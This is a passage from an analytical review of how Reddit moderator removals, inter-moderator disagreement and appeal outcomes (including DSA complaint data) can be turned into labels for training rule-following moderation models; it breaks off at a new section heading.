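Only 3% of the rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit, and some are very specific, such as r/otterable's "Your post must contain otters." This variety helps training, because a model trained on many wordings of similar rules is less able to memorise one of them.

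Four in five of these communities have no specific rule against hate speech, but this doesn't mean they accept it. Reddit's own policy applies everywhere, and moderators may think a rule such as "be civil" is enough. The survey also covers only what moderators wrote, so a rule they enforce every hour counts the same as one they have never used.

### Which rules moderators cite

Park and colleagues trained classifiers on the rules that Fiesler and colleagues had labelled, after setting aside the three broad types and combining the other 21 into nine. They then compared the types of rules in NormVio with the types that moderators cited when removing comments. The rules were spread fairly evenly across types, with many about format and content, while the violations were concentrated in incivility and harassment.

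Hate speech made up a small minority of the violations, although much of the research on abusive language has focused on it. Rules on incivility and hate speech together accounted for only 55% of the removed comments. Park and colleagues tested Perspective, a widely used general toxicity detector, and found that it missed 42% of the violations.

Park and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that most rules go unenforced. They collected only each moderator's latest 500 comments, so a rule that nobody cited in that sample may just not have come up. Many format rules also concern the titles, tags and images of posts, while NormVio is a corpus of comments.

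The counts also depend on how each community divides up its rules. In one NormVio case, a member of r/classicwow called another a stupid idiot, and the moderator cited the rule on civility. None of that subreddit's eight rules is specifically about harassment. In a community with separate rules for civility and harassment, the same insult might have counted as harassment.

NormVio cannot show how often moderators go beyond the written rules, because Park and colleagues kept only removals in which a moderator cited one. In a pilot, they found almost the same mix of violation types when they had to infer the rule from the moderator's explanation. This suggests that leaving out moderators who paraphrase a rule probably did not skew the data much, but it is not evidence about moderators who remove a comment without having any rule in mind.

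### Norms inferred from removals

Researchers have to start from the removed comments to find unwritten norms. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used their 2.8 million streamed removals. For each of the 100 subreddits, they trained a classifier on equal numbers of removed and kept comments. They then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment to predict whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed it if someone had posted it there.

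If at least 96 classifiers would remove a comment, the researchers took it as evidence of a norm shared across Reddit. Software then sorted these comments into topics, from which three annotators named eight shared norms:

- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- pornographic links
- attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
- unwelcome political views about Donald Trump
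- telling people that they are too sensitive
- abusing or criticising moderators

Chandrasekharan and Gilbert later arrived at the same eight with a looser threshold of 85 classifiers.

Written rules commonly cover several kinds of comment that moderators remove, including hate speech and personal attacks. But none of the 24 types of rule Fiesler and colleagues identified is a ban on criticising moderators. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the example of such criticism that Chandrasekharan and colleagues print is an obscene insult aimed at the moderators of r/news, which an ordinary civility rule would cover.

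The team also found 21 norms shared by groups of subreddits and 15 specific to single subreddits. It reports that most of the norms it identified do not appear in the written rules. Across 23 subreddits, for instance, most of the classifiers would remove comments that only express thanks. In r/AskReddit, they would remove references to history and arguments that cite Wikipedia, though no written rule forbids either.

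These findings are weaker evidence of what moderators want than they seem. They rest on predictions, and the classifiers' average F1 score was only 0.71, even on data in which half the comments were removals. The annotators could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined. Some of the norms they did name are hard to believe, such as one against "excessive hedging" in a group of 43 subreddits that includes r/nfl and r/politics. Moderators of r/nfl seem unlikely to remove comments for hedging. More probably, people hedge in long arguments, moderators remove many comments from those arguments, and the classifiers learned to associate hedging with removal. In that case, a builder who added "no hedging" to the rules would be adding a rule that moderators don't enforce.

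### Scoring expressions by their link to removal

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) looked for specific expressions that predict removal in each community. They reused the 2.8 million removals, added an equal number of kept comments, and trained a separate model for each of 97 subreddits.

During training, the software splits each comment in two by cutting out a random stretch. From "You asked a stupid question", it might take "stupid" and leave "You asked a … question", with a marker in the gap. The language model BERT reads the two pieces separately and gives each a pair of numbers, one for removal and one for keeping. The software adds the pairs and converts the sums into probabilities, and training adjusts the model until these match what the moderators did. Because the model scores each piece separately, the researchers can later enter a single expression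 and get an estimated probability of removal. "Trump" scores 1.00 in r/Games but 0.58 in r/politics, while "Russian" scores 0.73 in r/Games and 0.96 in r/politics, where people used it as an accusation.

To find out whether these scores reflect moderation, Kim and colleagues tested several models on 100 comments from each subreddit.

| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the subreddit's removals and reading whole comments | 0.81 |
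| The fragment method, with each comment in two pieces | 0.80 |
| The fragment method, averaging over every three-word stretch | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, given the name and the rules | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, given neither | 0.56 |

The fragment method performs almost as well as ordinary BERT when it has the whole comment in two pieces. But the expression scores come from short fragments, so the three-word result is a better guide to their quality. Short expressions capture much, but not all, of what moderators do.

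Giving GPT-4o the rules did not raise its average score. Kim and colleagues suggest that most violations are obvious without the rules, and that the criteria for the rest often cannot be inferred from them. The result has two other possible explanations, so it supports treating moderators' practice as the standard less strongly than it seems to. First, GPT-4o was asked whether moderators would delete the comment when it had only the subreddit's name, but whether the rules prohibited the comment when it had the rules. A model can answer the second question correctly and still disagree with the moderators. Second, the rules came from Reddit's API, which supplies current ones, so they were probably at least seven years newer than the removals.

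The rules did help in some unusual communities, raising GPT-4o's score from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games. These gains closed about a third and nearly half of the gap to BERT, respectively. One r/fantasyfootball rule bans separate threads about a member's own team, and phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal. But the same question is acceptable in the right thread, and the data does not record which thread a comment came from.

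### Comments that mention moderators

The word "mod" had an average score of 0.68 and scored above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. Kim and colleagues suspected that some of their classifiers would flag any mention of moderators, so they had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that contained the word without criticising anyone. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50 comments. Because the comments were synthetic, this test shows what the classifiers learned rather than what moderators do.

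The researchers then counted removals of real comments containing "mod". In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of these comments, and in 34% of subreddits, more than 80%. Taken at face value, this means that moderators in many communities remove almost every comment that mentions them.

Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, seem to have found the opposite. They collected 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 randomly chosen subreddits in 2017 and 2018. The average community removed 102 items that did not mention moderators for every one that did.

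Both findings can be true because Weld and colleagues measured the share of removed items that mention moderators, while Kim and colleagues measured the share of comments mentioning moderators that are removed. Kim and colleagues' figure also appears to come from data in which half of all comments had been removed, whereas they put the usual share on Reddit at about 5%.

In a hypothetical subreddit, moderators remove 5,000 of 100,000 comments. Fifty of the removed comments mention moderators, as do 100 of the 95,000 that stay up. Only 1% of removals mention moderators, close to what Weld and colleagues found, but moderators remove 33% of the comments that mention them (50 of 150). A balanced dataset would combine all 5,000 removals with 5,000 of the other comments, drawn at random. That draw would include only about five of the 100 surviving comments that mention moderators, so 50 of the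 about 55 such comments in the dataset, or 91%, would be removals.

The real figure is therefore probably closer to a third than to nine tenths, even in the subreddits with the highest rates, though that is still several times the ordinary removal rate. Not all of these removals are censorship, since some of the comments are abusive and some are about game modifications, which players also call mods. But a model trained on the balanced data would learn to associate the word itself with removal. If the model is meant to follow the written rules, the builder should keep the removals that fall under one of them, such as a rule on civility, and drop or relabel the rest.

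### Grounds outside the comment

Some removals have nothing to do with what the comment says. *The View from the Other Side* (2017), a study of the subreddit r/KotakuInAction, reproduces a warning that several other subreddits automatically ban anyone who posts in r/KotakuInAction. If moderators removed comments for the same reason, the removals would look random to anyone who saw only the text.

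Moderators may remove more items from one type of account without treating the account type itself as a reason for removal. Guo and Caine found that the odds of removal were 71.5% higher for items from throwaway accounts, which people create for temporary use, than for items from ordinary ones. Moderators may distrust throwaways, but Guo and Caine checked the removed throwaway items by hand and found that they broke a rule. People may therefore post more rule-breaking material from accounts they plan to abandon.

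Account age raises the same problem. Suppose the houseplant moderators remove every comment from an account less than a week old, to keep out spammers. If two people post the same advice about overwatering and one of them is new, the moderators remove only the newcomer's comment. If 20 of every 100 removals happen for this reason, a model that reads only the text and judges everything else perfectly will still miss those 20. On a test with 100 removed and 100 kept comments, its accuracy can be no higher than 90%.

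A model that scores higher may be using a substitute for account age. Newcomers ask more basic questions, so the model could raise its score slightly by treating basic questions as violations, but it would then also flag basic questions from long-standing members. If the age limit is a written rule, the builder can fix this by giving the model the account's age along with the comment. If the limit is only an AutoModerator setting, the builder should either add it to the model's rules or leave out the removals it caused.

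## Measuring how consistently moderators decide

Two moderators can disagree even when they have the same rule, thread and user history. If the houseplant team has six moderators and only four would remove the fern comment, the comment's label depends on who opens the queue. Training on such labels teaches a model about who was on duty as well as about the rules.

Researchers can measure consistency by asking moderators to judge the same cases without seeing one another's answers. They can also count the cases in a moderation log where one moderator reversed another's decision, or check for drift, where a team decides similar cases differently over time. These methods give very different results, mainly because a log contains a second opinion only if somebody chose to give one.

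### Agreement and chance

This example assumes that the houseplant team has a settled view of every comment, the one it would reach after a proper discussion, and that each moderator departs from that view in 10% of cases, independently of the others. Since a comment either stays up or comes down, two moderators agree when both follow the settled view (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both depart from it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which happens 82% of the time. Two moderators can therefore disagree in 18% of cases even though each is right nine times out of ten. Even a model that had learned the settled view perfectly would match only 90% of the labels that single moderators gave.

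High agreement is easy to reach when one answer is much more common than the other. Two moderators who each approve 95% of comments at random, without reading them, agree 90.5% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of cases on which the moderators agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if they decided at random but kept their usual removal rates. Cohen's kappa compares two people and uses each one's own rate, while Fleiss' kappa pools the rates and works for more than two. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

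Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the moderators. If the settled view is to remove half of the comments, P_e is 0.50 and the houseplant moderators' kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. If the settled view is to remove only 10%, each moderator removes 18% (nine tenths of the violations and a tenth of everything else). P_e rises to 0.70 and kappa falls to 0.39, although the moderators are as careful as before. Kappas from two communities therefore can't be compared directly if one removes a much larger share of comments than the other.

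The 82% figure also assumes that moderators make mistakes independently. In real moderation, their mistakes probably cluster in hard cases. If every moderator follows the settled view in 80 of 100 cases and decides the other 20 by coin toss, each still departs from the settled view in 10 cases on average, but any two moderators now agree in 90.

### Asking moderators separately

Few studies have asked moderators to judge the same comments. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) did so in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, a study of a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Of the 20 subreddits they approached, only this one agreed to everything, including access to its private log. Four of its 19 moderators reviewed 134 old comments. Two moderators judged each comment, and the two disagreed on 14% of them. (The paper's discussion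 gives 16% and a later paper by some of the same researchers gives 13%, a difference of a few comments.) Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 21%.

The moderators disagreed on 14% of comments. If their mistakes were independent, each moderator would have departed from the settled view about 8% of the time, and their answers should have conflicted with the team's original decisions about 14% of the time. They conflicted 26% of the time.

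The sample explains part of the gap. Koshy and colleagues deliberately included 20 comments that nobody had reported or removed, and these may have stayed up only because no moderator had looked at them. They also included comments reported under Rule 4, which covers misuse of the points members award when someone changes their mind. Moderators usually give a warning before removing anything under that rule. The rest of the gap may arise because moderators doing their real work are in a hurry or know the user's history. Whatever the cause, a second moderator from the same team reproduced the recorded decision only about three times in four.

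That makes a common research assumption look risky. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied the same subreddit, where moderators had removed 22,788 comments by hand in a little over three years. They assumed that every removed comment had broken a rule. This was reasonable for studying whether people behave better after a removal, but someone training a model on the same data would be treating every mistaken removal as correct.

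*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of a different discussion subreddit, found more disagreement. The subreddit's moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57% of comments, so the moderators' 77% agreement was a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

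The r/ChangeMyView study also surveyed 798 of the subreddit's users. Users supported most of its five rules, with average ratings above 4 out of 5, but often disagreed with how moderators applied them. The correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. Rule 1 requires direct replies to a post to challenge the poster's view. Users predicted that moderators would remove 39% of the comments reported under it, but moderators had removed 80%.

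Koshy and colleagues found that showing users the list of rules and asking which ones each comment broke made their answers match the real decisions only slightly better, and the improvement was too small to rule out chance. On the 134 comments that moderators had also judged, two users disagreed with each other 28% of the time, twice as often as two moderators. The moderators evidently share an understanding of the rules that the short public text doesn't convey, so a model given only that text would lack it, as the users did.

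Written standards still help somewhat. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had censored. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written standards and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinions. Some of that difference could come from a change in how often they called a post a violation, which also affects kappa.

People can also agree on a decision and disagree about the rule. One moderator may remove an insult as uncivil while another would have removed it as harassment, and a study that records only "remove" or "keep" counts this as agreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) measured both kinds of agreement with AI models that applied the policy of Bluesky, a social network. Two of the researchers then judged the cases on which models had disagreed. The kappa between the two researchers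 was only 0.27 for the decisions and 0.25 for which parts of the policy supported them. The cases were selected because they were hard, so the figures are little evidence about ordinary posts, but a test of exact-rule accuracy will include some cases like them.

### Conflicts in public logs

Alipour and colleagues made the largest count of conflicts in real moderation. Their data covers 4,272,178 approvals and removals over five years in 24 subreddits that chose to publish their logs. Most are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Each had to have at least 250 disputed cases that ended in approval and 250 that ended in removal, so communities with few disputes are missing. The data stops on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, in case language models changed how people moderate. It includes 783 human moderators and 67 bots, which the researchers identified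 by words such as "bot" in their names.

Disputed cases account for 578,251 actions, or 13.54% of the total. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one case in seven, but the percentage is a share of actions rather than cases. Each disputed case contains at least two actions, so there can be at most about 289,000 disputed cases, which is no more than 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the log.

In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human acted last, and in 93% of those the human approved a comment directly after the bot had removed it. About four in five disputed cases are therefore a human restoring a comment that a bot removed, which can happen even when the moderators agree about the rules. For example, one subreddit's filter for a banned topic removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word includes the letters "tren".

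Whether someone corrects such an error depends on the community. Filters in political subreddits removed comments for the word "idiot", including one by a user who was "scrolling comments like an idiot", but human moderators there rarely reversed these removals. An undisputed bot removal may therefore be either correct or a mistake that nobody fixed.

The moderators' reasons show which subjects cause disputes, though only 594,000 comments had a usable reason. Alipour and colleagues grouped 29,000 different texts into 472 clusters and assigned each cluster to a type of rule by hand. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when members of one subreddit descend on another to disrupt it) were also more common among disputes. Format rules made up about 11% of undisputed cases, as expected, since requirements such as title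 length are easy to check.

Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. The researchers excluded these comments before comparing reasons, but the 13.54% figure covers the entire log. If one moderator hides a thread of 300 comments and a colleague restores it after checking, the log could gain 300 disputed cases even though both moderators were following the same plan.

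When two human moderators contradicted each other, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experts correct less experienced colleagues. The gap is statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 65 days, but it is small for teams whose members may have joined years apart. If every pair had joined two years apart, the senior moderators would need to make only 53.5% of the reversals to produce this gap. Junior moderators may also hesitate to overrule senior ones, which would produce a gap even if both were equally good at applying the rules.

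### Two figures that conflict

Alipour and colleagues also write that 53.86% of disputed cases involve only human moderators. This can't be true if 87% of disputed cases begin with a bot.

The 53.86% figure is most likely the human share of the actions in disputed cases, although this is an inference, since the paper doesn't define it that way. If every disputed case had exactly two actions, the reported sequences (87% from bot to human, 7.79% from human to human, 4.47% from bot to bot and 0.73% from human to bot) would make humans responsible for 51.7% of the actions. A few longer cases with extra human actions could easily raise that to 53.86%.

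The difference matters for studying real disagreements about rules. On this reading, at most about 22,500 disputes, or 0.6% of the comments in the log, began and ended with a human, whereas the paper's wording implies that most disputed cases did.

### Why the log understates disagreement

Moderators disagreed on 14% and 23% of comments when researchers asked them separately, but human moderators visibly contradicted each other on well under 1% of comments in the public logs. The samples differ, since the logs contain a lot of easy spam and the 134 comments from r/ChangeMyView were mostly ones that someone had reported or removed. But the gap would still be large if the cases were identical.

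A conflict enters the log only if a second moderator looks at the case, disagrees and acts. If moderators disagree on 18% of cases and a second one looks at 5% of them, the log will show conflicts in 0.9% of cases. If half of the moderators who disagree leave their colleague's decision alone, that falls to 0.45%. Some do leave it alone, and one moderator told Koshy and colleagues that the team tries to back up its members' decisions even when others might disagree.

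Moderators may not know how much they disagree. Five of the eight moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed for *Venire* thought disagreements were rare. Some had small teams or simple rules, which could make disagreements less likely, but the interviewee from r/ChangeMyView pointed out that moderators seldom learn of each other's decisions.

The cases that get a second look are also unrepresentative, because the second look is often prompted by a new report or a user's appeal. To estimate how often moderators disagree, a team needs to draw decided cases at random, hide the first decision and ask another moderator to judge the same cases. With 400 cases and a disagreement rate of 18%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The estimate doesn't cover comments that nobody made a decision on, unless the team samples those too.

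### How hard disputed cases are for models

Alipour and colleagues tested whether the text of a comment is enough to predict the final decision. Their measure, pointwise V-information or PVI, compares two predictions:

PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y)

Here *y* is the final decision and *x* is the comment's text. The first term uses the probability that a trained model gives to the decision after reading the comment. The second uses the probability of that decision without any text, which is how common it is. With equal numbers of approvals and removals, the second term is log₂ 0.5 = −1. If the model gives the final decision a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 0.85, and if it gives it 0.1, the PVI is −2.32. A negative PVI means that the final decision was less probable with the text than without it.

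The researchers drew a balanced sample of 24,000 cases and trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on four fifths of the sample at a time, so that it scored only comments it hadn't been trained on. One comment from a human dispute read in part "after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". The moderators finally removed it, and its PVI was −2.89, meaning the model gave removal a probability of about 7%. Nothing in those words breaks an obvious rule, so the reason for removal must lie in the thread, the user's history or the moderator's mood.

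Disputes between humans were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions. Cases in which a human corrected a bot were slightly easier, which fits the idea that most were plain filter errors. Undisputed cases with a bot were also hard to predict, probably because bots often act on things outside the text, such as account age.

The researchers then showed each comment to six language models, along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The table shows each model's macro-F1 against the last action in the log.

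| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50 on a balanced sample, so the models did little better than chance on cases that people disputed, and some did worse. But the score of 0.61 on undisputed cases is also poor, so disagreement between moderators can't explain most of the difficulty. The models didn't have the surrounding conversation, and some comments had been removed along with their threads.

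In the published abstract, Alipour and colleagues call further work on the models "unpromising" because disputed cases are inherently harder. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. PVI measures what one small model can learn from the comment alone, so a low value may mean that the case is ambiguous, the missing context would settle it, or the label is wrong. The six language models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. A stronger model still couldn't guess what a moderator saw on a user's profile, but it might use that profile well if the developer supplied it.

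The labels also limit how high a model can score on human disputes. In each one, at least one moderator chose the opposite of the label. If two equally competent moderators disagree and chance decides which acts last, even a model that reads the rules perfectly will match the label only half the time.

### Drift

Moderators' standards may also have changed over the five years. Alipour and colleagues pool the years and don't test for this. A rising removal rate doesn't by itself show that a team has become stricter, because people may have started posting worse comments. The rules may also have changed, or a lenient moderator may have left, shifting the team's decisions without any individual moderator becoming stricter.

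A better test is to mix old and recent cases, hide their dates and have the current moderators judge each one under the rules in force when the comment was posted. If they match 85% of last month's decisions but only 73% of those from three years ago, ordinary disagreement can't explain the difference, because it affects both sets. With 200 cases in each set, the 12-point gap would have a margin of error of about eight points. Some of the gap could still come from slang or events that the moderators no longer remember.

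Asking moderators to judge their own old cases again distinguishes changes in individual moderators' judgment from changes in the team. The r/ChangeMyView survey gave each of its four moderators five comments they had judged before, but 20 comments are far too few to measure how often moderators decide differently the second time.

### Panels for the cases that need them

Several moderators can vote on a case to make the decision more reliable. If each moderator independently errs in 10% of cases, a majority of three errs in 2.8%. Volunteers don't have time to decide every case three times, so Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a tool that recommends which cases should go to a panel. Its model takes a comment and a moderator's identity as input and predicts how that moderator would decide. Repeating this for the whole team gives a predicted vote. The model can be trained on ordinary logs,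 in which most cases have only one decision, because the logs include each moderator's decisions on many different cases.

The researchers first simulated panels using a public collection of comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of the five raters. Sending just over 30% of the comments to a panel gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. The researchers then paid 34 people to apply r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, with only one label per training comment to imitate a moderation log. This time about 60% of comments had to go to a panel. The model and the people themselves were both 62% accurate at predicting whether people would disagree.

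Choosing cases where the decision conflicted with the predicted majority improved consistency the fastest and found the most disagreements. Choosing cases on which the model expected an even split found more disagreements than choosing at random, but hardly improved consistency, because when a team is split almost evenly, a second and third vote are nearly as likely to side with the minority as with the majority.

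Six moderators tried Venire on real r/ChangeMyView comments, pretending to be new to the team. They started panels for borderline cases, such as a comment that called another user a Marxist, which only some people would take as an insult. One moderator also wanted a panel for a comment that didn't break the rudeness rule but seemed to deserve removal anyway. A vote on that comment would mix up whether the rule covers it with whether the community wants it.

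### Choosing a label

Five houseplant moderators judge the fern comment. Three would keep it and two would remove it. One of those two is the team's most senior member and acts last. Someone building a corpus could label the comment in four ways.

| Method | Label for the fern comment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last action | Violating | Depends on who acted last |
| Majority | Compliant | Needs several independent votes |
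| Senior moderator | Violating | Teaches one person's reading of the rule |
| Distribution of labels | 40% violating, 60% compliant | Also needs several votes, and gives no single answer |

The last action works well when a human has corrected a bot, as in most disputed cases in the public logs, but poorly when humans disagree. In those disagreements, the senior moderator's view is only a little better supported, since the evidence for it is an average gap of 51 days. Seniority may matter more when the other moderator has just joined.

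A majority vote removes scattered mistakes, but it hides the difference between a 3–2 split and a 5–0 decision. Training on the distribution of votes keeps that difference. If two of five moderators call a comment a violation and the model assigns a violation probability *p*, the penalty is −[0.4 log *p* + 0.6 log(1 − *p*)], which is lowest at *p* = 0.4. The model therefore learns to give less certain predictions where the team is divided, and a developer can send those cases to a person. However, the 40% vote share mixes real ambiguity in Rule 4 with moderators' carelessness.

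A sensible plan for a rule-following model is to accept human corrections of bots, but leave disputes between humans out of the main test and score them separately. Having at least three moderators independently judge each of a few hundred randomly chosen cases would show how high a score on the main test could reasonably be. When moderators disagree, the builder should ask why before choosing a label. If the houseplant moderators disagree only about whether "self-promotion" includes a link on a profile, they can add a sentence to Rule 4 and judge those cases again.

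## Using appeals to correct the labels

An appeal gets a case reviewed again without convening a panel. It can also add an argument from the commenter, which a panel usually lacks. If the fern owner explains that she sells nothing and a moderator then restores her comment, a corpus builder has a good reason to change its label from violating to compliant. But reviewers also grant appeals because someone apologised, or because a platform never produced the evidence, and neither shows that the comment followed the rules. Logs like those that Alipour and colleagues studied don't distinguish these cases, since they record a reversal the same way whether or not anyone appealed.

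### Appeals to the moderators who made the decision

On Reddit, an appeal goes to the whole moderation team through modmail, so the moderator who removed a comment may also decide whether to restore it. A moderator who misread Rule 4 will probably misread it again, so a rejected appeal is weak evidence that the removal was right. The organisation behind Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, avoids this problem by having someone other than the original moderator review each appeal (*Moderation Decisions and Appeals*).

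The most detailed evidence on Reddit appeals concerns bans, which moderators must allow people to appeal. A ban punishes a person, so lifting it doesn't necessarily mean that the comment behind it was acceptable. The moderators interviewed for *AppealMod* looked at how users behaved elsewhere on Reddit and asked them why they thought they had been banned. They favoured users who apologised or showed that they now knew the rules. Sometimes, though, the conversation revealed that a moderator had made a mistake, such as misunderstanding a joke.

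Some communities forbid users to argue against a ban. r/techsupport's *Appeal a Ban* allows no excuses or arguments and requires users to admit wrongdoing directly, state that they have read and understood the rules, and promise not to break them again. Users banned by mistake therefore can't honestly appeal. A successful appeal there is a pardon, so the comment should keep its violating label. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, calls a request an "appeal" if the user disputes that a violation occurred and a "reinstatement" if the user agrees to fix the violation and comply in future. A corpus builder could sort reversals in the same way and change a label only when someone has successfully disputed the violation.

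According to Lemmy's *Moderation*, the administrators of a server can act on any content there, so users can appeal to them over a moderator's decision. Users can also dispute the decisions recorded in Lemmy's public log. *Appealing the ban of yogthos@lemmy.ml from worldnews@lemmy.ml due to "spam"* is a public post about a ban that a server administrator imposed in March 2024. Its author found that the banned user had written 19 of the community's latest 119 posts, while the next most active member had written 15, but argues that this isn't spam because the 19 posts covered varied topics and sources. Anyone can read both the administrator's stated reason and a detailed objection to how the administrator understood "spam".

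The record is incomplete even on Lemmy. One user, Kalcifer, found that the log showed the title of a removed post but not its contents. Another, Draconic NEO, described privately messaging administrators when moderators dismissed reports without acting on them.

### A field experiment on ban appeals

*AppealMod* also reports a randomised experiment in r/pics, a picture-sharing subreddit with 29 million members. Between April and August 2022, 880 people appealed against bans. The researchers left 438 in the ordinary process and assigned the other 442 to a bot, which hid each person's messages from the moderators until that person had filled in a form. The form asked what they had done, how they would behave in future and which rule they had broken. It also showed them five comments and asked which ones the community should allow. The form took a median of less than five minutes, but only 131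 of the 442 people completed it.

Moderators granted 48 appeals in the ordinary group and 42 in the form group. The researchers conclude that the form mainly put off people whose appeals were insincere or abusive. Completion rates support this, since people completed the form after 33% of non-toxic first messages but only 9% of toxic ones. The researchers also trained a classifier on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether moderators would grant an appeal. People with better predicted chances were more likely to complete the form.

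The evidence that the form kept few people from appealing successfully is weaker. So few appeals were granted that the form could have cut the success rate by as much as 40%. *AppealMod* acknowledges that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder. If so, a dataset of completed appeals would contain too few of their cases.

The experiment also shows that a reversal rate can change easily, because the form raised it by changing who reached the moderators. Moderators granted 11% of the appeals they could see in the ordinary group and 32% in the form group. The researchers assigned people at random, so both groups should have contained about the same share of mistaken bans.

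What people write in their appeals needs sorting too. In a pilot of the form, 11 of the 34 people who completed it said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the ban message gave a reason. *AppealMod* also summarises an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people used their appeals to defend their behaviour, add context and question the platform's policy. Many didn't know what might persuade a moderator, and they almost always asked for human review. The design of the appeal didn't affect how fair people found the process, but no appeal in the experiment could succeed, so a real process might produce a different result. Facts about the case and arguments about what the rule means are useful for labelling, but a complaint that the rule is unfair doesn't justify relabelling a comment that broke it.

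### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two stages of appeal. They can first complain to the platform under Article 20 about a decision against their own content or a refusal to act on something they reported. They can then take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body under Article 21. The body can't impose a binding decision on the platform, but the platform must engage with the body in good faith.

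The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so these data largely show how companies apply their own rules.

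More recent figures vary widely between companies. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, finds that platforms reversed their decisions on 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. The companies reported these numbers themselves and may define a complaint differently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined data from the eight largest social media platforms for the same half-year and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight.

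Nobody outside the platforms can train a model on those 17.7 million reversals, because the reports contain only totals. The platforms themselves may not have many arguments from users who appealed. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process doesn't let users submit explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denies that it is breaking the law.

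The out-of-court bodies publish more, but their headline figures need careful interpretation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre checks whether decisions by six social media platforms followed each platform's own policies. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which also administers Meta's Oversight Board. When the centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default.

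Of its 10,285 decisions, 7,378 were defaults in the user's favor. Staff examined the content in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform in 1,714 of them. Users therefore won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which staff examined the content. Within that group, users won 52% of the cases where the platform had removed the content and 63% of those where it had left the content up.

A default shows only that the platform didn't send the content, not whether the content broke a rule. The outcomes of defaults and reviewed cases differ most for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it overturned only 35% of the platforms' decisions in those cases. A builder who treated every default as a correction would conclude that platforms are nearly always wrong to suspend people.

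User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has the same problem. Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of them User Rights staff, report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the body found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. Of the disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights decided 66% without the information it needed. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 7,770 out-of-court decisions across all bodies, 85.5% of them against the platform, but that total presumably includes many defaults as well.

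Platforms also give in before a body has ruled, which happened in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases. The platform may have seen that it was wrong, or may have decided the case wasn't worth the trouble. These concessions are better evidence than defaults because someone at the platform chose to change the decision. A corpus should still record them separately from rulings.

Researchers also can't infer a ruling from whether the platform restores the content. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases, compared with around 13% for Meta's platforms.

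### What a reasoned decision adds

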